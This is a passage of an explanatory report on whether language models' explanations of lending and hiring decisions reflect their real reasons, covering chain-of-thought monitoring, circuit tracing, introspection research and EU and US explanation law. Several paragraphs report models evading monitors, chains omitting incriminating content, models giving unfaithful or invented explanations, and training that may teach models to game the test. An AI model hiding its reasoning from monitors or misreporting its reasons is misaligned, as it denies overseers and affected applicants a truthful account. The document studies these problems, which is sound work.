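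According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much maths without written reasoning can surely assess an €8,000 loan that way too. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at evading monitors in some tests. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

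Developers have begun to publish such results, as Korbak and colleagues asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, which includes an outside evaluation by AISI. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a finding from that chapter that Astra's chains contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes more systematic reporting. It lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work and suggests an indicator for each, so that outsiders can see where monitoring first fails.

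Training might also reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose chains had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed them, and monitorability improved in all three. This may help monitors more than applicants, because a chain can be very informative about the output without naming its cause.

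### Summaries in place of the reasoning

The woman and the bank might both be unable to see the chain. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the main providers' documentation offered businesses building on their models as of 22 May 2026. OpenAI supplied a summary of the reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic had settings for the full text, a model-written summary or nothing, and the default for some of its most capable models was nothing. Google let developers view the thinking process in its cloud console. A bank's access to the reasoning depended on the provider, model and settings it chose.

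A summary is newly generated text, so a reason can be lost there as well as in the chain itself. If a summary doesn't mention the postcode, a reader can't tell whether the chain omitted it too or mentioned it once in 3,000 words and the summary left it out as a minor detail. Summaries also tend to make reasoning look tidier than it was. If the model reversed its assessment of the woman's employment twice before refusing her, a summary that reads "the model considered her employment history and debts" hides how close the decision was, which she would want to know before appealing.

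Outsiders who see only a summary of the chain also cannot run the experiments that made chains worth taking seriously, such as cutting a chain off after the second sentence or planting a mistake in it. Altering the summary would not help, because the model did not use it to reach the answer. In this respect a summary resembles an explanation written afterwards. The bank can still change the woman's file and run the model again, as it could with a counterfactual, but that tests the decision and not the stated reasoning.

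There is a reasonable argument for keeping raw chains away from users. Korbak and colleagues note that visible chains would let users spot and report problems, but would also pressure developers to train the chains to look safe and avoid legal or reputational trouble. That training could make the chains less faithful to the model's reasoning. The paper makes no recommendation. A bank would feel the same pressure if it gave every rejected applicant the chain behind the decision, since its lawyers would soon ask the supplier for chains that never mentioned neighbourhoods.

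Regulators and auditors could receive the raw chains of thought while applicants receive summaries. Auditors could then compare the summaries with the chains and search thousands of chains for factors that should not be there. An applicant would still depend on someone else to check that her summary matched the chain and that the chain included what had counted against her.

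## Checking a model's account against what happens inside it

An auditor who can look inside the model can trace the calculations behind an output and see whether the stated reasons match them, which is a more direct check than comparing a summary with a chain of thought. If the bank's model gives the woman's eight months in her job as the reason for refusing her, tracing might show whether anything about employment contributed to the word "refuse".

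### Drawing the path from prompt to answer

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe their method for checking a model's account against what happens inside it. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show how strongly each step of a calculation influenced later steps and the next token. Ordinary feature attribution scores only the inputs, not the steps between them and the output.

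The steps in between are hard to read because a single unit of the network usually takes part in many unrelated calculations. The method therefore replaces some units with more readable ones.

1. Train a substitute for the layers that process each token separately. It has to reproduce their output with a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units features too, but they are patterns inside the network, not inputs such as income.
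2. Label the internal features by looking at the passages that activate them most. One that is active mainly in text about Texas gets the label "Texas".
3. Run the model on one prompt, and correct the substitute until it gives exactly the same output. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The substitute also copies the model's attention patterns, the weights it gives to earlier tokens.
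4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the features that have little influence on the output, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Test the graph on the original model. Suppress or activate a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution in step 4 is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the earlier feature s is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the later feature t on this prompt. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up to its total input.

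*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut that skipped "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Because they made this change in Haiku itself and not in the substitute, the result is good evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step.

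### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Haiku also correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other found the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. A graph of this conversation contained the same parallel calculations as before. The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does combine the last digits, but it gets the tens from an estimate rather than by carrying a 1.

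Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing in that process tied those explanations to the method it had developed for adding. The mismatch is harmless for addition because both methods give the right answer. But a lending model's real and stated methods could give different answers for some applicants, and those applicants would have the most reason to complain.

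Other explanations were more accurate. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku answered disturbed vision and explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, but the graph contained a group of features for it. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about a poor appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis, so the stated reason did contribute to the original answer.

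In a third case, Haiku recommended asking a man with fatigue and swollen ankles about chest pain, and gave a list of sensible clinical reasons. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared the possible diagnoses in the way its list implied.

### How much of the calculation a graph shows

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

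Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps in several ways, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. Without the corrections for a particular prompt, their best substitute chose the same next token as the model in 50% of cases, in a test that left out the prompts that were easiest to predict. With the corrections, the outputs always match, so what matters is how much the output depends on the error nodes. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt through readable features. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 80%. Removing minor features makes the graph about ten times smaller and typically loses another 20% of the explanation.

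Attention is a more serious omission. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because features marking the correct answer were active next to that letter, but little else. It did not show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct, because that depended on attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. A bank that asks a model to choose between "approve" and "refuse" could get an equally uninformative graph. Anthropic's researchers have since added a way to trace attention, which confirmed some of their earlier guesses, but they still list many open questions about it.

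These gaps make the graphs better for confirming that a factor mattered than for ruling one out. If suppressing a "postcode" feature turned the woman's refusal into an approval, the bank would struggle to deny that her postcode mattered. If no such feature appeared, her postcode might still have influenced the decision through an error node or the attention patterns. As with gradients, a bank that rents its model would have to leave the tracing to the supplier.

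### Can a model predict itself?

In the addition case, the model's explanation did not match its calculation. Other researchers have tested whether models have any access to their own internal states.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict facts about their own answers, such as the second letter of the word they would write or whether they would choose the short-term option. The models had to make these predictions without first writing the answer or any reasoning. The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first. If the first model had learned only from these examples, the second should have predicted it equally well.

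On kinds of task that were not in the training, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples did not close the gap. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although they had not trained it on any predictions about the new behaviour.

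Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then describes it. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" internally and report the second letter, "u". This would require real access to an internal state, the answer, but no information about why the model would write "Fuji".

The advantage also disappeared where it would have been most useful for explanations, in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict properties of longer texts, such as the tone of a film review they would write, and the training did not consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

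### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested self-knowledge more directly by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

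A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This rules out cases where the model mentioned the concept first and inferred the injection from its own words. In Lindsey's tests of 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the commercial models produced no false alarms. Some versions trained to avoid refusals produced many, as did models that had received only their initial training on text. Injecting concepts did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a tendency to agree does not fully explain the successes.

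Opus 4.1 did much worse without an explanation of the set-up. When it was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", its answers in 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had detected the planted concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and reply with the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had planted the activity pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model claimed that it had meant the word and made up a reason for choosing it. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier activity to judge whether the reply was its own. It still invented the reason, so a model asked to explain a refusal may invent its explanation too.

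Later experiments with open models suggest that success rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving Llama 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas similar information helped a Qwen model. It also cites an experiment in which weakening a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

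In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer a simpler explanation for such results. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual only when someone had planted a concept, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would do just as well. They added trials in which an ordinary prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct change to its internal activity. Four open models often reported these concepts as planted too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not repeat the test on Lindsey's model, which might do better.

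Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the words of the input did at least as well. When they changed the labels to no longer follow the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

A stricter standard for introspection requires a model to represent its own state as a state, not merely react to it. A short program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity passes a threshold would be accurate, but few people would call that introspection. The difference may matter less to an auditor, who can use an accurate alarm however it works. A more practical problem is that even a reliable alarm would not identify what caused an ordinary refusal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites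 evidence that models can notice a planted concept and still make up which one it was.

### Training models to report better

If models rarely report their reasons accurately by default, developers could train them to do so. Developers would need examples of accurate reports, so they would need an independent way to find out what affected each answer.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to predict the results of experiments on the original. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, removed it, and recorded whether and how the answer changed. In another, they replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from a different prompt. A prediction counted as correct only if it stated both whether the output would change and what it would become.

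| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | Internal activity replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 64% |

The trained copy did better than a different model given the same training, so some of the improvement probably came from its similarity to the model it was describing. In a third task, models trained to describe one type of internal feature could also describe other internal activity. But Li and colleagues trained models separately for each kind of question and did not test whether learning to report hints helped a model report anything else. They recommend always checking these reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

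Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied something closer to a credit decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats according to fixed weights for size, ceiling height and three other attributes. The models saw only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and measured how well these correlated with the weights it reported. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the estimated ones.

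| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before that further training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same preferences, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last two rows are the most encouraging, because training on reports about artificial preferences also improved the models' reports about their existing ones. However, every task involved weighing attributes, so it is unclear whether the benefit extends to other kinds of decision. Plunkett and colleagues also do not claim that the models introspected. Learning a preference may simply have taught the models to describe it correctly.

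For a bank, a report like this would resemble the points on a scorecard. A regulator could ask how heavily the model weighs postcode in general and compare the answer with the model's decisions. Even with a correlation of 0.74, the report could be very wrong about individual factors, possibly including the one that matters to the woman.

Joglekar and co-authors at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-5 Thinking to write "confessions". After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and the reward for that account depends only on its honesty. Admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer. The confession is checked against a grader's judgement of what the model did. In new situations designed to provoke faults such as cheating and invented facts, the model often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. A confession could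 reveal that the bank's model ignored an instruction not to consider postcode, but it would describe what the model did more than explain why it reached its decision.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the tests with inserted words and hints into a reward for explanations. They inserted either a single word or a biased remark, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

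The score was the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned the insertion. Suppose 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 did not, and the model mentioned 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The correlation would be (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.60. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would score zero.

Training raised the correlation for the biased remarks from near zero to 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. For single words, it reached 0.536 and 0.404, respectively. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, with a best score of 0.691, but hardly carried over from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama trained on single words scored 0.178 on biased remarks, and Llama trained on biased remarks did not improve on single words. Qwen showed no similar transfer.

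Cheah and colleagues also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got much better at detecting this influence, but still left it out of their written explanations.

### Learning the test instead

Training a model on any such reward may teach it an easier way to earn the reward than reporting accurately. Cheah and colleagues checked for two shortcuts. The models did not copy more of the question into their explanations, which would have made them more likely to include the inserted word. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of naming the wrong factor but gives the reader less information.

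A third possibility is harder to exclude. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update these records as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old records, and not from better disclosure. For example, an explanation that cites the teacher's opinion can become accurate because the model starts giving that opinion more weight.

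The model could also learn which insertions usually matter. Most readers would expect a teacher's opinion to sway an answer more than a stray adverb, and a model can use the same general knowledge without access to its own calculations. Li and colleagues guarded against this by training a second model for comparison, but Cheah and colleagues did not. The weak transfer between kinds of insertion is what one would expect if the models had partly learned to recognise the test.

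Confessions have a similar weakness. Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removes the incentive to hide a fault to protect the answer's score, but the method still relies on honesty being the easiest way to satisfy the grader. If the grader cannot detect a fault, a model may score just as well by admitting to something minor or to nothing.

Developers can reward accurate disclosure only for influences they have measured. A bank that has changed the postcode in thousands of files and recorded the results already knows how much postcode matters, and can tell applicants without asking the model. A self-report would be most valuable for an influence nobody had thought to test, such as the branch manager's remark in the woman's file, but the evidence that training carries over is weakest for such influences.

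Auditors could reduce the risk by testing models with factors and methods that developers did not use in training. Once a developer has rewarded a model for mentioning hints, a good score on hints is weak evidence that its other explanations are accurate. The same would apply to attribution graphs if developers trained models to agree with them.

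## What laws and company rules ask of language models

A bank or employer has little reason to test an explanation in these ways unless some rule requires the explanation to be true. The GDPR comes close to requiring this, but mainly for decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes a separate right to an explanation in Article 86. That right also covers decisions that people make with the help of software.

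### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not include a right to explanation. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm. The consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right, and legislators added it late in the drafting.

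Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, "any affected person" may ask for an explanation if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The phrase "they consider" means that an applicant who suspects discrimination does not have to prove it before asking.

The person has to ask the deployer for an explanation. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its professional work, such as a bank that refuses a loan. The company that trained the model has no duty to the applicant under this article.

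The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The areas covered include education, employment, law enforcement, migration, the courts and essential services such as credit. A system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. AlgoSoc warns that companies may stretch these exceptions to cover their own systems, in which case they would not have to explain anything under Article 86.

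The deployer must have made the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system, but the system need not have decided alone. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body whose algorithm flags people suspected of fraud for officials to investigate. The GDPR's right to explanation often does not cover such mixed procedures.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of "the role of the AI system" in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The role is procedural, such as whether the software gave advice or sorted people into groups, while the main elements are part of the decision itself, which a human may have made. Neither phrase mentions faithfulness, and the article has no equivalent of the words "actually applied" in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. An employer might therefore take "main elements" to mean whatever grounds it is willing to defend.

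BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a stricter reading of Article 86. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice used the purpose of the right to explanation to decide what people were owed, and BEUC would interpret Article 86 the same way. People need the explanation to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it, so it should cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how these led to the outcome. This is persuasive, since a false explanation would be a poor basis for a complaint. But the Court was interpreting the GDPR, and BEUC itself wants official guidelines because it fears that Article 86 could otherwise become a formality.

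Article 86 also applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated decisions about personal data. For credit, Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points to Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. If a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, Article 18(8) entitles that person to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all. The woman refused an €8,000 loan would probably rely on the directive, even if a clerk had reviewed her score.

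### Has the right started to apply?

In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. On a plain reading, it did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the amended Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act as a whole applies from that date, with some exceptions. For systems in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions.

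Two law firms support this reading of the amendments, though neither discusses Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III and does not change other duties connected with high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* advises companies to check the date of each provision rather than assume a general delay.

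But an employer that received a request today would have two defences. One is that no system is legally high-risk yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which Article 113 does not postpone.

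The other defence concerns older systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The Act's original wording was broader. It exempted operators of older high-risk systems from nearly the whole regulation until such a change, so the exemption would cover Article 86 too.

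The right has formally existed since August 2026, but most people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use it, and longer if the system is old and unchanged. They may also not know that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, because the duty to tell them is in the postponed part of the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list Article 86 among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026.

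### An employer that ranks CVs

Suppose 300 people apply for a bookkeeping job. The employer has a language model give each CV a score out of 100, with a paragraph of reasons. One applicant scores 61, does not get an interview, and asks why.

The employer's system would almost certainly count as high-risk once the classification rules apply. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 put tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates in that category, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Under Article 25, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as an employer that pastes CVs into a general chatbot, takes on the duties of its provider, although that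 article is also among those postponed.

Which right the applicant has depends on what the recruiters did. If they opened only the 20 highest-scoring CVs, the software in effect rejected the other 280 people by itself, and the GDPR would normally apply. If they read all 300 with the scores beside them, the decision was a mixed one, and Article 86 is the more likely basis for a request. The employer may then be tempted to copy out the model's paragraph of reasons. It would be safer to limit the reply to things it has a way of knowing:

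| What the employer might say | What it needs in order to say so truthfully |
|---|---|
| "A language model scored your CV 61 before a recruiter read it." | Its own records |
| "We told the model to look for bookkeeping experience, a qualification and knowledge of our software." | The instructions it wrote |
| "We interviewed 18 of the 20 highest-scoring applicants and 2 of the other 280." | A simple count |
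| "With two more years of experience, your CV scored between 70 and 76." | Repeated runs on a changed copy of the CV |
| "The model marked you down for a gap in your employment." | Runs with and without the gap, because the model's own paragraph is not enough |

The first three statements would explain the system's role quite well, and the employer could make them without understanding the model's internals. The count of interviews is especially informative because it shows how closely the recruiters followed the scores. A statement that "a human made the final decision" would also be true, but it would obscure the scores' influence.

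The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. The recruiter may sincerely say that the applicant had too little experience, without knowing whether the CV would have looked better with a score of 81 at the top. The employer could find out by having recruiters read some CVs without scores. Article 86 does not expressly require this, and an employer could argue that the recruiter's stated reason is the main element, regardless of how the score influenced it.

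The model's paragraph can still be useful if the employer labels it properly. The employer could write, "The model's written assessment mentioned a gap in your employment." That accurately describes a document in the file without claiming that the gap lowered the score, and the applicant can correct the assessment if there was no gap.

### What suppliers and model makers owe

An employer that buys its ranking system will need the supplier's help to answer such a request. From December 2027, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Where applicable, the supplier's instructions must include the information deployers need to do this. Günther and colleagues suggest that their explanation cards could meet part of this duty, and that deployers could use the cards to write the explanations they must give under Article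 86. The technical standards that suppliers will rely on are still being prepared, so it is not yet clear how much information suppliers will have to provide.

The Act gives the company that trained the underlying language model different duties, which for makers of general-purpose models are mainly about documentation. They must describe the model to the authorities and to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties concerns a particular answer or gives a rejected applicant the right to request anything.

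These rules are further along than Article 13. They have covered new models since 2 August 2025, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, and makers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The law therefore already requires a good deal of documentation on what a model is and how its maker built it, but a person rejected with the model's help can still be left without an explanation. For example, the employer might learn from the documentation that the model handles long documents poorly, but not whether this affected the CV that scored 61.

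### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, an applicant can obtain the specific, principal reasons, and a statement that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. Under the official interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

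This rule is narrower than Article 86 but much clearer that the stated reasons must be true. A bank that copied a language model's reasons into its letter would break the rule if the model had relied on something else, however sensible the reasons sounded. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the rule to complex algorithms in guidance from 2022 and 2023. Under that guidance, a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision, or choose the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the real one. An agency can withdraw guidance, but the statute itself requires specific reasons. The statute covers only credit, so the rejected bookkeeper would have no equivalent federal right.

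California's privacy regulations go further on jobs. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must explain its logic to people who ask, so that they can understand how it processed their information to produce the result. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose recruiters actually assess every CV would probably fall outside them, and Article 86 is most useful in that situation.

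### Does everyone get an equally good explanation?

Language models that write rejection letters could give some applicants a full account and others a single dismissive line, and no applicant could notice the difference from their own letter alone. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested for such differences with 80 short scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for the person's name or another sign of their sex, race, age or religion. Veldanda gave five models the decision and asked them only to explain it, which produced 400 pairs of explanations. Software then compared each pair on measures including length, number of separate reasons, tone, hedging and reading difficulty.

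The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, but the test used would nearly always produce that result. It checked whether the typical size of the difference, ignoring direction, was above zero, and two generated texts are seldom exactly the same length. The study also did not compare names from the same group, which might have produced differences just as large.

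The differences that keep their direction are more informative. A positive figure in the table means that the group named first got more.

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Separate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3 (significant) | +1.25 (significant) |
| Racial minorities and white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55 (significant) |
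| People in more than one minority group, and others | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

Across five measures and five comparisons, only four of the 25 directed differences were significant. The fourth was that explanations for Muslims were slightly harder to read. The most worrying result is that explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons, but it comes from only eight scenarios. The study found no significant difference for race. The study is therefore weak evidence that models systematically give minorities worse explanations.

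It is better evidence that explanations can change a lot for no good reason. The explanations for the two names differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Whatever the cause, it is hard to see how both explanations could be "clear and meaningful".

Veldanda also told the two models with the largest disparities either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, tone, hedging or reading difficulty. The instructions did reduce disparities by 78% to 95% on a measure of how much an explanation changes when the decision is reversed, but Veldanda points out that everyone may simply have got equally generic text. A fixed template for the letter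 would probably work better, because it would guarantee everyone the same headings and about the same amount of detail.

The study did not include human ratings of the explanations, and it could not test whether they were faithful to a decision, because the models had not made the decisions they explained. Much the same limit applies when an employer lets recruiters decide and uses a model only to write the letters. The model can write a longer or kinder letter, but it has no information about the recruiter's reasons unless the recruiter supplies them.

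### Rules for the model's own conduct

The AI Act places its duties on organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written rules about what their models should tell people, including about the models themselves.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, treats self-explanation as a matter of honesty. Claude should not lie about itself or its reasoning, though it may decline to share information about itself. The reasoning it writes before an answer can be exploratory, but should reflect what drives its final behaviour. Anthropic's reason, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that as AI systems gain influence, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them, "both about themselves and about the world".

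OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), a model should by default not mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. But OpenAI withholds the raw chain of thought from users and developers because it may contain unsuitable material and could benefit competitors.

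Both companies also let businesses keep the instructions they give a model confidential. Suppose the employer puts a chatbot on its careers page and instructs it not to discuss the scoring criteria. If the rejected bookkeeper asks the chatbot why he scored 61, it can decline to answer without breaking its maker's rules, provided it does not invent a reason. The employer's legal duties stay the same. The bookkeeper can still ask the employer directly, and under Article 86 or the GDPR, the prompt's confidentiality would not by itself justify withholding an explanation.

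These rules come closer than Article 86 to requiring faithfulness, because they concern the model's reasoning and not just the main elements of a decision. But a rule against lying does not give a model accurate information about itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by the method taught in school, its account was wrong, but there was no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. A model could follow the honesty rule as well as it can and still give the bookkeeper a false reason.

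Companies also cannot guarantee that a model will follow the rules. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and it promises to be open about this, for example in its system cards. OpenAI has published rates of compliance with the *Model Spec*: 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover the whole document, including how models handle sensitive requests and conflicting instructions, so they do not measure how often a model described its reasoning correctly.

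## Whether an explanation must report the real cause

A model can explain its decision with a good reason that did not cause it. Suppose the bank's language model refuses the woman's €8,000 loan and writes that she owes €9,000 on an income of €1,800 a month, which leaves little room for another repayment. The figures are correct, and many careful lenders would refuse her for that reason. The bank then runs her file 100 times with a postcode from a richer part of town, and the model approves the loan 96 times. With her own postcode and half the debt, it still refuses her nearly every time. Her postcode caused the refusal, and her debts made almost no difference.

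The paragraph about debt is a justification, meaning it gives reasons that support the decision, whether or not those reasons caused it. A causal explanation would have to include the postcode.

The justification serves some of the purposes of an explanation. The woman can follow it, check the figure for her debts and have the bank correct any mistake. It also helps establish who is responsible, because a bank that signs the letter must be prepared to defend the reason it gives. But it misleads her about why she was refused, so she will contest the wrong point. For an auditor looking for discrimination, it is worse than no explanation, because it makes a suspicious refusal look routine.

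An auditor could still use the explanation to compare the woman with other applicants, which she cannot do herself. If her debts are enough to refuse her, the bank should also have refused other people with the same income and debts. If it lent to most of those who live in richer areas, debt cannot be the whole reason it refused her.

### Is a good reason enough?

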